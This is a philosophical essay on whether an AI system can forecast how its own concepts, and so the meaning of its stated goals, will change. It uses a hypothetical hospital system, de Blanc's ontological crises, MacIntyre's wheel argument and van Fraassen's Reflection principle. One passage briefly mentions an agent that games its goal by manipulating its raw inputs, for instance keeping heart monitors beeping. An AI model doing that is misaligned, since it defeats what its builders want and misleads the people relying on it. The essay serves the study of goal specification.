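# Can an AI system forecast how its own concepts will change?

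## What it means to revise a concept, and what a forecast of it could say

Conceptual change happens when a thinker starts to sort the world into different kinds than before. Psychologists study it in children who are learning what matter or number is, and historians and philosophers of science study it in episodes such as the arrival of Darwin's theory. The topic also comes up in artificial intelligence, because people state a system's goals using certain concepts, and a system that continues to learn may not keep the concepts it started with.

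When asked what it is aiming at, even a perfectly honest system can answer only in the concepts it has now. Such an answer is a goal report. If learning later changes those concepts, the same sentence may come to describe a different aim. Can the system forecast how its concepts will change without already changing them?

### Concepts and beliefs

The most useful account of concepts for a question about machines treats a concept as an ability to sort cases and draw inferences from the sorting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of the concept of a cat, which might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to infer certain things about cats. Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are abilities. The default view in cognitive science is that they are mental representations, something like words in an inner language, while followers of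 Gottlob Frege take them to be abstract meanings. The ability account is useful here because an outsider can test an ability in a person, a formal model or a neural network without first settling what inside the network counts as a representation.

A thinker uses concepts to form beliefs, and can change a belief without changing the concepts in it. Someone who learns that the cat is in the garden changes a belief, but their ability to recognise cats stays the same. Revising a concept changes how the thinker sorts cases, or which concepts the thinker has at all. As a rough test, a concept has changed if the thinker judges a case differently when every particular fact about it is held fixed.

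The test is only rough, because no one has a list of which beliefs make up a concept and which are just opinions about the things it covers. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, calls drawing that line a challenge for psychologists. Her standard for conceptual change also requires more than a changed verdict. A whole set of concepts, defined in terms of one another, must arrive together, and the earlier set must have been unable to express some of them.

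Revisions come in several kinds:

- A distinction added: a biologist who already recognises whales learns to pick out narwhals among them. (Decision theorists call this refinement.)
- A possibility added: when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, as Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, recount, the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision, and today it would. (This is expansion.)
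- One concept split: early experimenters in Florence had a single notion, "degree of heat", where physics now has heat and temperature.
- Two concepts merged: Darwin gave up the distinction between species and varieties.
- A concept dropped: chemists stopped explaining fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off.

Adding a distinction and splitting a concept look alike, but the difference matters for forecasting. A new subcategory leaves the old category intact, as every narwhal is still a whale. The reference article *Learning CONCEPTUAL CHANGE* explains that after a split, the parent concept has no role left and looks incoherent from the new standpoint. Its example is the child's idea of weight, which combines "heavy" and "heavy for its size". The first is a total amount and the second is a ratio, so no adult quantity matches the child's idea. Carey reports that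 such children confidently say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. On her account, the child thinks of heaviness as a property that a large piece of Styrofoam has and a small piece lacks, so an adult who takes the statement as a mistake about weight has misunderstood it.

The philosopher Paul Thagard ranked conceptual changes by how radical they are. *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) describes the mildest change in his ranking as adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") and the next as adding a rule ("whales eat sardines"). Thagard held that formal theories of belief revision could model only those two. Bozdag and De Benedetto replied with a system that revises networks of concepts directly. It covers every change in the ranking except the most radical, in which the principle behind the whole classification changes, as when Darwin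 went from grouping organisms by form to grouping them by evolution.

If the network in their system has never contained orcas, someone who wants to tell it that Bob is an orca must also supply the concept of an orca. This bears on forecasting because the formalism describes how a thinker should absorb a new concept once it has arrived, but does not produce the concept.

### Three ways an AI system's concepts can change

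An AI system's concepts can change most quickly within a conversation. For example, a user might give a language model a new policy on who counts as an emergency case, and the model then sorts by that policy for the rest of the exchange. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay the same, so the next conversation starts from the old sorting unless the system keeps notes. Further training does change the weights, so its effects carry over to every later conversation. The developer may also replace the system with a successor, which may have learned its concepts from different data.

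The rest of a conversation is plainly part of an AI system's own future. What the system becomes through further training usually is too, just as a medical student's future as a doctor is hers, because the later weights develop from the earlier ones. Unlike a student, though, a system can have more than one future to forecast, because a developer can train several versions from one starting point or keep the old version running beside the new one.

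A system that forecasts the concepts of a successor trained from scratch is forecasting another system's concepts, not its own, even if the successor takes over its job and the exact wording of its goal. A successor trained largely on its predecessor's outputs falls somewhere in between. In every case, the people who rely on the goal report have the same practical worry, that the wording can stay the same while the concept behind it changes.

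### The hospital system

A hypothetical AI system assigns beds, equipment and staff in a hospital. Its goal report is "keep every patient alive", and the report is honest. The system learned what "alive" means from patient records in which heartbeat, breathing and responsiveness occur together and disappear within minutes of each other at death. It has never had to pick one sign over another until the hospital buys ventilators, which can help maintain breathing and heartbeat in an unresponsive patient.

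The medical concept of death changed in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, the traditional standard was some minutes without response, breath or pulse. It rested on the assumption that the brain, heart and lungs would stop functioning together, since a destroyed brain stopped the breathing and then the heart, and a stopped heart soon destroyed the brain. In the 1950s, mechanical ventilation made it possible to keep the heart and lungs working after the brain was destroyed. The clinical overview *Brain death* dates the first account of this condition to 1959, when Mollaret and Goulon described a comatose patient who did not breathe unaided and had no brainstem reflexes or electrical activity in the brain.

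In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed to count patients in an irreversible coma as dead. In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues (1968) wrote that the absence of a heartbeat had been an accurate enough criterion for death as long as the brain died within minutes of the heart, but that modern life support had made it invalid.

Their review of the law shows how firmly the older concept held. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided a case about Lucy Smith, who lay in a coma for 17 days after a car accident that killed her husband at the scene. The petitioner argued that the two had died at the same instant, and offered medical proof. The court refused to consider it because "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". No finding about her brain could have changed the verdict, because the court did not take the question to be about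 the state of her brain. Ten years later the committee proposed to let such findings decide, which counts as a revision of the concept by the rough test above.

Some would dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard division between the concept of death, the criterion for it and the clinical tests, and in 1981 a presidential commission held that the heart-lung and brain criteria give a view of the same phenomenon. On that reading, the concept stayed the same and doctors only learned that a heartbeat is poor evidence of life. That may well be a fair description of medicine, but it does not apply to the hospital system, whose concept consists of the three signs and includes no underlying idea of death for them to be evidence of.

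The system now has a patient whose brain has entirely and permanently stopped working, but whose heart still beats and whose chest rises with the ventilator. At least three concepts of "alive" fit every record the system learned from. A patient might be alive as long as any sign of life remains, only until one of the signs is permanently lost, or as long as the brain keeps some function. Under the first concept, the ventilator stays on. Under either of the others, the system can give it to somebody else without changing its goal. The system could truthfully report its goal as "keep every patient alive" under all three concepts, so the hospital cannot tell from that report what will happen to the ventilator.

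Beecher and colleagues recommended that doctors declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator. Otherwise, they pointed out, doctors would be turning it off on a person who was still alive under a strict application of the law. Their stated reasons for the new definition included the burden on families and hospitals, the need for beds, and disputes over organs for transplant. So anyone trying to foresee the new concept in 1950 would have had to foresee what people would need it for, as well as what ventilators could do.

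### A goal that loses its definition

Peter de Blanc (2011) set out the general form of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. De Blanc considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which assigns each possible state in the ontology a number for how good it is. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at some temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If quantum physics then replaces its classical physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not mention them at all. The goal no longer applies to anything, and the agent cannot plan until it gets one that does. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

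One way round it is to define the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which do not change when its theory does. De Blanc rejects this, because the inputs are only a proxy for what the builders want and the agent may learn to manipulate them. (The hospital version would be a system that keeps the heart monitors beeping.)

He proposes translation instead. The agent's utility function U is defined on its old ontology, O₀. If a map φ takes each state of the new ontology, O₁, back to O₀, the agent can value a new state s by translating it and applying the old function, which gives U(φ(s)). The map can also be probabilistic and spread one new state over several old ones, in which case the value is an average of their utilities.

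To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair that lets each ontology simulate the other as well as possible. Testing a pair means translating a state into the other ontology, predicting the effect of an action there, translating the result back, and comparing it with the direct prediction. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. After translation, the two ontologies should also give matching predictions of what the agent will sense.

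He tried this on an agent whose model of a corridor has four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched ends with ends and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, which is the intuitively correct result.

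The corridor is an easy case, though, because the square that translates badly doesn't affect the goal. In the hospital, the goal depends on the state that translates badly, which is the ventilated patient. If "alive" is worth 1 and "dead" is worth 0, and the map sends this patient half to each, the system will value the patient at one half. Neither the Arkansas court nor the Harvard committee took a position like that.

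De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and says that it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and is not computationally tractable for large ones. It has a more basic limit for forecasting, because the search for φ cannot start until O₁ is available. However, he suggests that a programmer might write down a family of ontologies in advance and have the goal translated into each before switching the agent on. That would amount to a forecast, but only of the revisions the programmer had thought of.

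### Five levels of forecast

Forecasts of a conceptual revision can be divided into five levels of ambition. Each level below includes an example of a forecast the hospital system might have produced before the ventilators arrived.

1. That some concept will change. "At least one concept in my goal will come to sort cases differently."
2. Which one, and under what conditions. "'Alive' will change if machines can keep the heart and lungs going after the brain has failed."
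3. How much its verdicts will move. "Of the patients I would call alive today, about one in two hundred will count as dead." (The number is invented.)
4. Which named cases will change sides. "Take a patient with a heartbeat who responds to nothing, makes no effort to breathe in three minutes off the machine, has no reflexes, and is the same a day later. I would call her alive now, and later I will not."
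5. What the new concept will be. "Being alive will require a brain that still has some function."

Only the fifth is a content forecast, meaning that it predicts what the new concept will be. Other kinds of forecast predict that the old concept will change, where it will change, or by how much.

Being able to forecast at one level does not always mean being able to forecast at the others. An actuary with good data on past revisions might manage the third level without knowing which patients are affected. Someone who knows the new concept exactly can work out the verdict on any patient whose condition is known, but cannot say how many verdicts will change without knowing who will be admitted.

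A correct list of cases also doesn't determine the concept. The patient described at level four is dead whether death is the loss of all brain function or the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness. But a patient in a vegetative state who breathes unaided is alive on the first definition and dead on the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the second definition has wide support among philosophers but is not the law anywhere. The question isn't settled in medicine either. Doctors in California declared Jahi McMath dead by neurological criteria in 2013, and she was declared dead again in New Jersey in 2018, when her circulation and breathing had stopped. A forecaster in 1950 who aimed at level five would have had trouble even saying what would make the forecast correct.

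Steele and Stefánsson hold that an agent can never predict what it will become aware of, but can learn to recognise the situations in which its awareness is likely to grow. On this view, an agent could make forecasts about new possibilities at the first level and part of the second, but not at the fifth.

The hospital system may be able to do better than that. It already has separate concepts of heartbeat, breathing and responsiveness, so it could describe the ventilated patient before encountering one by going through the combinations of signs that its records do not contain. That would give it candidates for the fourth level and cases to warn the hospital about, though not the verdicts on those cases. The child with one concept for weight and density has no such combinations to go through, and could at most point to the piece of Styrofoam.

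## The view that to predict a new concept is already to have it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that no one can predict a radically new concept, because describing it requires already having it. The child who can only point to the piece of Styrofoam could say much more if she had the concept of density, but then the concept would not be new to her. If MacIntyre was right, an AI system cannot describe some of its later concepts in advance, however well it knows itself.

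### The invention of the wheel

MacIntyre argued against the hope that social scientists could predict society as astronomers predict eclipses. He defended his general position in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) and in a lecture that year, which Syscoi's *Alasdair MacIntyre* lists as *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs*. His argument about concepts is in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) and starts from an example he credits to Karl Popper.

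Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

As a set of premises, the argument is this:

1. To predict that someone will invent a particular thing, you have to say what it is.
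2. To say for the first time what it is, is to invent it.
3. Nobody can invent in the future what somebody has already invented.
4. So nobody can predict the invention.

MacIntyre extends this to every discovery that consists mainly of working out a radically new concept. His examples include quantum mechanics, Athenian tragedy and Kant's theory of knowledge. He says that computers that could reflect on information, pursue goals and make decisions would also be as unable as people are to predict radical conceptual innovation, even if an engineer could explain every movement in them electronically.

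Applied to an AI system, the argument is that the system cannot forecast the content of a concept it has yet to acquire. To do so, it would have to state what the new concept will be, and a system that can state what a concept is already has it.

The argument covers only predictions made on rational grounds, so a prophet who happened to mention wheels before their invention wouldn't refute it. It also covers only radically new concepts. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before there were any, but MacIntyre replies that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas.

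His premises allow a Stone Age speaker to predict that *something* will change how people move heavy loads, without saying what. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, which summarises the chapter, overstates the argument when it concludes that you can't predict a world-changing event like the invention of the wheel.

MacIntyre also considers the objection that, on his own view, he can't rule out that a genius will one day find a way to predict these things. He replies that he has no proof against it and can only say that he can't make sense of the suggestion.

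### What concepts add to Popper's argument

Popper's own argument was about knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* presents it, new knowledge has strongly influenced human history, and no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. So no society can predict what it will come to know, or the part of its history that will depend on it. (Popper backed this with an argument about calculating machines, which bears on whether any system can fully model its later self.)

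Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's main premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers on an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question he doesn't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam has any such questions.

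This also counts against MacIntyre's argument. A system lacks any concept it has yet to acquire, but it may already have most of the concepts it will use in ten years. Whether it does depends on the system and the subject, and no argument about the meaning of "predict" can settle it.

MacIntyre adds a reason why a missing concept limits prediction more than a missing fact does. A doctor in 1950 who didn't know whether patients ever recovered from a certain kind of coma could still state both possible answers and say how likely each was. She couldn't do this for a possibility she lacked the concept to describe. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes a passage that makes the same point about the Romans, who could not predict how electronic computers would affect society because they had never thought of them.

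MacIntyre uses a theorem of Alonzo Church to argue that no program could pick out which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't seem to follow, because Church ruled out a method that settles every formula, and a program without such a method could still be right about some. But even if MacIntyre were right, the program would lack only the knowledge of which formulas will be proved, not the concepts needed to state them, since it could write down every one of them today.

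### Concepts that only experience can teach

MacIntyre assumes that describing the wheel is enough to give someone the concept, but there may be concepts that no description can convey. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way. Her examples include tasting a durian and becoming a parent.

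She draws on a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson argued that when Mary leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red.

Jackson meant this as an objection to the view that all facts are physical, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary learns no new fact and only gains abilities, such as recognising red things by sight and imagining red when none is in view. That reply does little to weaken Paul's argument, because if concepts are abilities, Mary has still acquired a new concept that her textbooks could not give her.

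Together, MacIntyre and Paul present a forecaster with a dilemma. If describing a new concept is enough to acquire it, she acquires it by making the forecast. If describing it is not enough, her forecast leaves out what is new about it. Either way, she can't say what the concept will be before she has it.

Mary can predict more than this suggests, though. Before she leaves the room, she can say on which day she will gain the new ability. Because she knows everything about light and eyes, she can also list the objects that will look alike in color to her, such as ripe tomatoes and fire engines, but not grass. She could be right about every item on the list and still be unable to sort the objects by looking at them. A language model that has only processed text might be in a similar position before its developer gives it images, whether or not it has experiences.

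Paul's larger claim is that people can't decide in the usual way whether to become parents, because they can't know beforehand what the outcome would be worth to them. Steele and Stefánsson reply to this with an argument that depends on their account of planning. Paul's distinction between describing a concept and having it is the part of her work that is useful for forecasting, and it is also a problem for MacIntyre. If Mary can describe how she will sort colours without being able to sort them, then saying what a concept is doesn't always amount to having it.

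### Predicting a concept without saying what it is

People often refer to things they can't describe. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because other people could tell the difference. A system could refer to its future concepts in the same way and say, "I will sort patients by whatever my successor means by 'alive'." This forecast is probably true, and the system needs no new concept to make it.

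MacIntyre's answer is in his discussion of decisions. He imagines a chess player who knows from experience that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. The player is wondering whether to move his knight or his bishop when someone tells him that his brother was in this position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but he still can't predict whether he will move the knight or the bishop, which is what he is trying to decide.

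A forecast about "whatever my successor means" has the same weakness, because the hospital can't learn from it whether the ventilator will stay on. According to Arabatzis and Kindi's *The Problem of Conceptual Change in the Philosophy and History of Science*, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend held that old scientific concepts and their successors refer to completely different things. If that can happen to "alive", the hospital can't assume that the successor's concept will cover roughly the same patients.

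Still, the chess player could call his brother. Similarly, if the developer has already trained the successor and is running it alongside the old system, the hospital knows from the phrase whose verdicts to check.

A forecaster can be more informative by describing the job the new concept will do. The Stone Age speaker might predict that one person will be able to move a load that now takes six. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set. But several things can usually do the same job. A canal boat or an ox would also fulfil the prediction about the load. The speaker canavoid this by adding details until only a wheel will fit, but he would then be describing a wheel.

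It is less clear than the story suggests how many details that takes. The Engines of Our Ingenuity dates the first spokes to about 2000 BC and reports that earlier wheels were solid slabs made from boards. Their makers also had to learn that wheels work better when they turn freely on a fixed axle, because two wheels attached to a rotating axle can't turn at different speeds when a cart rounds a corner. Swivelling front axles are barely 2,000 years old. So the speaker who mentions spokes describes a feature the first wheels lacked, but he hasn't told his friend how a cart would turn corners. A forecaster can give any of many partial descriptions between "something that will make loads easier to move" and a cart that steers.

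David Lewis showed in 1970 how descriptions of this kind can define a theory's new terms using only vocabulary that people already had. He wrote out the whole theory, replaced each new term with a variable, and defined the term as whatever plays that variable's role in the theory. Such a definition could state the content of a forecast in present concepts, but someone has to have the theory before they can write it out. The method is therefore more useful for explaining a new concept than for predicting one.

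A forecaster in 1950 might have predicted that doctors would need a concept of death that let them take a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working off a ventilator without being accused of killing her. That would have been an impressive forecast, though it fits both the whole-brain definition of death and the one based on consciousness.

### Having a concept and adopting it

Suppose a bus company decides that from January it will charge the child fare to anyone under 16 instead of under 14. In November, a driver can say exactly whom he will count as a child in the new year. Until then, he keeps charging fifteen-year-olds the full fare. He has the new concept and has made an accurate content forecast, but he hasn't started sorting passengers by the concept.

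A system can have a concept and still be about to adopt it. The wheel example hides this possibility, because a person can't invent something and still be about to invent it. Strictly speaking, the system's concepts have already changed once, since it now has an additional one available. But the concept in its goal is the same as before, and that concept determines what happens to the ventilator. The hospital would not be disappointed if the system announced that it now understood the concept it was going to use next year.

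The new concept also needn't be new to anyone but the system. MacIntyre's speaker has to explain the wheel for the first time in history, while a hospital system in 1970 could learn about brain death from any neurologist on the staff. The neurologist can predict what the system will learn without paradox, because she already has the concept.

A physics teacher can predict that the child will acquire the concept of density and tell her so, but if the child has nothing to build the concept from, she learns only a word. Telling her also requires that someone has already settled what the new concept will be. If the hospital hasn't yet chosen a definition of death, the neurologist can explain the candidates to the system but may not know which one the hospital will choose.

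That second limit comes from decisions. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, suggested that many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves partly determine what those events are. Declaring someone dead is plausibly such an event. A forecaster who understood every candidate definition of death would still have had to predict how doctors, courts and families would come to interpret their own actions.

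### Combinations and primitives

The wheel isn't obviously a radically new concept by MacIntyre's own standard. Someone who has watched a log roll downhill, and who has words for "round" and "turn", has most of what is needed to form the concept. Existing words are evidently enough for the speaker in the story, who explains the wheel in a language that has no word for it.

This is a serious problem for the argument. If a forecaster can describe a future concept in the words she has now, the concept looks like a combination of old ones, and MacIntyre exempts combinations. If she can't describe it, she can't make the prediction, so she never invents the concept by predicting it. The story about the wheel is therefore a poor guide to radically new concepts. The forecaster would be unable to predict those for the simpler reason that she has no words to describe them.

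Many new concepts seem to be combinations of existing ones. Even Mendeleev's predictions of undiscovered elements relied on a pattern among elements he knew. Jerry Fodor and Susan Carey disagreed about whether there are also new concepts that are not combinations, and about how anyone comes to have them.

Fodor argued from the 1970s onwards that nobody can learn a primitive concept, meaning one that has no other concepts as parts. In a typical laboratory task, an experimenter shows people cards, tells them which ones belong to an invented category, and asks them to find the rule. To find that the rule is "green or triangular", someone must consider it as a hypothesis, which requires already having the concepts of green and triangular. Fodor thought that all concept learning works like this. On his view, learners can combine concepts in new ways, but the primitive concepts must either be there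 from the start or arrive by some process that isn't learning. He also thought that most everyday concepts have no definition, so he had to count surprisingly many of them as unlearned.

His argument resembles MacIntyre's, with a learner in place of the predictor. To test the hypothesis, the learner must already have the concept.

Carey replied that learners can have a symbol before they have a concept to go with it. Many two-year-olds can recite the first few number words, much as they would a nursery rhyme, but if an adult asks for three toys they hand over a fistful. Over the next year or so they work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before it, and this gives them the meaning of the rest. Until then, the later words are what Carey calls placeholders, meaning that the child knows their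 order but not what they stand for.

Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the child's evidence fits other lists equally well, including one that starts again after some number, as the hours do on a clock. On their view, a child who draws the right conclusion must already know something about how numbers work. That would support Fodor, but the dispute continues.

If Fodor is right, a system that learns only by testing hypotheses can only form combinations of the concepts it already has. In principle it could list them all in advance, but the list would be far too long to be useful. If Carey is right, learners can acquire concepts they had no means of expressing at the start, and they would have to learn those concepts before they could forecast their content. But they might be able to tell that a concept is missing. For example, a child who knows that "seven" comes after "six",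 and that she doesn't know what either word means, already knows something about a concept she will later have.

Fodor's argument gives little reason to think that a neural network already has the concepts it will later acquire. Further training can change how a network sorts cases without the network formulating a hypothesis. Fodor allowed that primitive concepts might be acquired by a process other than learning in his sense, and training may be such a process.

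### Which forecasts the argument rules out

MacIntyre's argument counts against only the fifth of the five levels of forecast, the content forecast, and it doesn't rule out all content forecasts. The hospital system could forecast that "being alive will require a brain that still has some function" as soon as it had the concept of brain function, whether it built that concept itself or got it from a neurologist. The forecasts it can't make are about concepts that it can't build and that nobody can explain to it.

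At the fourth level, the system has to name cases that it will later classify differently. It can describe the ventilated patient using the three signs it already knows. It can also predict that it will later call her dead without knowing the principle behind that verdict, just as Mary can know where the tomatoes will go without seeing red.

A system that could predict the later verdict on every possible patient could already sort patients by the new concept, which is a large part of having it. So MacIntyre's argument does apply to a complete list of cases, though not to a list of ten patients.

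A third-level forecast gives a number, while a second-level forecast names a concept and the condition under which it will change. The second-level forecast "'Alive' will change if heartbeat and breathing can continue in a patient who has permanently stopped responding" uses only concepts the system already had before ventilators arrived. It does require the idea that some signs of life could continue without the others, but that is a new combination of familiar signs, much like Verne's flying machine.

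MacIntyre more or less grants the first level himself. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, took his position to mean that nothing social could be scientifically explained or predicted, and rejected it. MacIntyre's position in *After Virtue* is less sweeping. He accepts that researchers have explained why discoveries are more frequent in some periods than in others, even though nobody could have predicted the discoveries themselves. Similarly, a hospital system with a record of how often medical concepts had changed could have good grounds for predicting that one of the concepts in its goal was likely to change within twenty years, without any idea of what would replace it.

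## The view that a coherent agent has already allowed for its future changes of mind

MacIntyre's argument allows for the hospital system to predict that it will one day call the ventilated patient dead, but probability theory raises a different difficulty. If the system predicts this because it expects to know more later, it seems to have a reason to call her dead today, and then there is no change left to forecast.

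People reason this way too. If someone is certain that honest reporting in tomorrow's newspaper will convince her that her bank has failed, she can believe it today.

### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into a rule in 1984 and called it Reflection. It concerns credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Write P₀(A) for an agent's credence in some claim A today, and Pₜ(A) for its credence in A at a later time t. The rule is:

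P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r

The upright bar means "given that". If an agent supposes that its later credence in A will be r, its current credence in A should be r on that supposition. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle a year earlier, as van Fraassen acknowledges in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995).

An agent usually doesn't know what its later credence will be, but it may know how likely each value is. By the law of total probability, its credence in A today is the average of its credences in A on each supposition, weighted by how likely the supposition is:

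P₀(A) = Σ P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = r) × P₀(Pₜ(A) = r)

The sum runs over every value r that the later credence might take. Under Reflection, the first factor is just r, so:

P₀(A) = Σ r × P₀(Pₜ(A) = r)

The right-hand side is the agent's expected later credence. An agent that obeys Reflection therefore has the same credence today as it expects, on average, to have later.

Suppose the hospital system is estimating the probability that a patient will be breathing unaided by Friday, and she is due for a scan tomorrow. The system's credence will be 0.9 after a good result and 0.3 after a bad one. If the two results are equally likely, its credence today has to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

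Conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence, leads to the same figure. When an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in A should be the credence it already had in A on the supposition that E was true. A coherent agent has therefore already allowed for its future changes of mind in the sense that it already has its response to each possible result, and tomorrow it only has to find out which one applies.

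Van Fraassen argued that any agent that always conditionalizes will satisfy Reflection. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) reports Jonathan Weisberg's correction that the opinions an agent will actually arrive at may differ from the ones it thinks it might arrive at. To satisfy Reflection, the system therefore also has to believe that it will respond to the scan by conditionalizing.

### The betting argument

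Van Fraassen's original argument was that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose the system expects the same two credences tomorrow, but its credence today is 0.5. It then considers $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the patient is breathing unaided by Friday. A bookmaker who knows the system's credences, but knows no more than it does about the patient, can offer three trades:

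1. Today, the system sells the bookmaker the ticket for $50.
2. Also today, they make an even bet on the scan. The system wins $30 if the result is good and loses $30 if it is bad.
3. Tomorrow, the system buys the ticket back at whatever it then considers a fair price, which will be $90 or $30.

| | Good scan | Bad scan |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | +$50 | +$50 |
| Bet on the scan | +$30 | −$30 |
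| Purchase of the ticket | −$90 | −$30 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

The system has its ticket back, so it owes nothing on Friday whatever happens to the patient. It considered each trade fair at the time, but it has lost $10. The loss equals the difference between its initial credence of 0.5 and its expected later credence of 0.6, multiplied by the $100 at stake. If its initial credence had been 0.6, the three trades would have cancelled out. If it had been 0.7, the bookmaker could have made the same profit by reversing the trades.

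Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Briggs gives a general version in which the first bet is cancelled unless the agent's later credence in A is r. If d is the agent's credence that this will happen, and n is its credence in A given that it will, the agent is guaranteed to lose d × |r − n| for every dollar at stake.

Some philosophers don't accept that a sure loss of this kind is a sign of irrationality. *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) calls the argument fallacious. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) describes critics who find Reflection so implausible that they distrust every argument from bets made at different times, including the one for conditionalization.

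By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on bets either, because he thought they brought in an oversimplified theory of decisions. He described a weather forecaster who announces at six in the evening that there is a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster's own manual for processing the overnight data guarantees that he will announce less than 20% by eight the next morning, whatever the data show. Something is wrong with his procedures even if nobody bets on the weather.

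Van Fraassen drew a more general principle from this example, that an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may come to have. He applies this principle to expected values as well as credences, and so recovers the exact rule for agents with precise credences. If the principle applied only to credences, it would seem to allow the system a credence of 0.5, which lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

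To do this, he defines a quantity that is 0 unless the agent's later credence in A is exactly x. If it is x, the quantity is 1 − x when A is true and −x when A is false. Whatever the agent's later credence is, its later expectation of this quantity will be 0. The range of possible later expectations contains only 0, so the agent's current expectation must also be 0. A short calculation then gives P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x.

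### Forecasting the size of a change but not its direction

In the scan example, the system's credence will rise or fall by 0.3, with equal probability. The expected change is zero, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the change, is 0.3. So the system can tell the hospital today that its credence will move by 0.3 tomorrow, but it can't coherently expect a rise on average, because its credence today would then be too low.

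A coherent agent can still predict which way its credence is more likely to move. If its credence in a claim is 0.9 and tomorrow's test will settle whether the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that its credence will rise by 0.1 and a 10% chance that it will fall by 0.9. The agent can correctly forecast that it will probably become more confident, even though the average change is zero.

The more certain a coherent agent is of something, the less it can expect its opinion about it to change. If its credence is p, the standard deviation of its future credence can't exceed √(p(1 − p)). It reaches this limit if the agent expects to learn the truth for certain. The limit is about 0.49 for a credence of 0.6, but only about 0.1 for a credence of 0.99.

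At the third level of forecast, the hospital system predicts that about one in two hundred of the patients it would call alive today will later count as dead. Suppose it expects to discover that it was wrong about those patients, but has no idea which ones they are. For each patient it would call alive, its credence that the patient is alive should then be at most 0.995. That is high enough for it to make the forecast and still call all of them alive.

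A fourth-level forecast is about a specific patient. If the system is sure that its credence that she is alive will fall to 0.05 once it has better information, then under Reflection its credence should be 0.05 already. In this case, forecasting the change does require the system to make it now.

Van Fraassen compares violations of Reflection to Moore's paradox. "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will rain tomorrow" could easily be true, but nobody can coherently believe it. Similarly, the patient could be dead without the system realising it until next week. The system can't coherently believe both things today, though its developer can.

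### Sirens, drugs and forgetting

All of this assumes that the later opinion is worth adopting. Ulysses knows that steering towards the sirens would wreck his ship, and he expects that once he hears them sing, he will believe that steering towards them leads to peace and happiness. Under Reflection he ought to believe this now, but he has good reason to tie himself to the mast instead.

Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six kinds. One counterexample is David Christensen's story of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman who knows she is about to take LSQ has learned nothing about whether she can fly. In an example from William Talbott, a woman eating spaghetti expects to forget what she ate. Later she will remember only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten, so her credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1, but this gives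 her no reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti.

Frank Arntzenius found a case in which the agent keeps all her real memories and still shouldn't defer to her later self. Monks are escorting a traveller to Shangri-La, and a coin toss decides whether they go through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, the monks will replace her memories of the journey with memories of mountains. She is now on the mountain path and can see where she is. When she arrives, she won't be able to tell whether her memories of the mountains are real, so her credence that she came that way will fall to one half.

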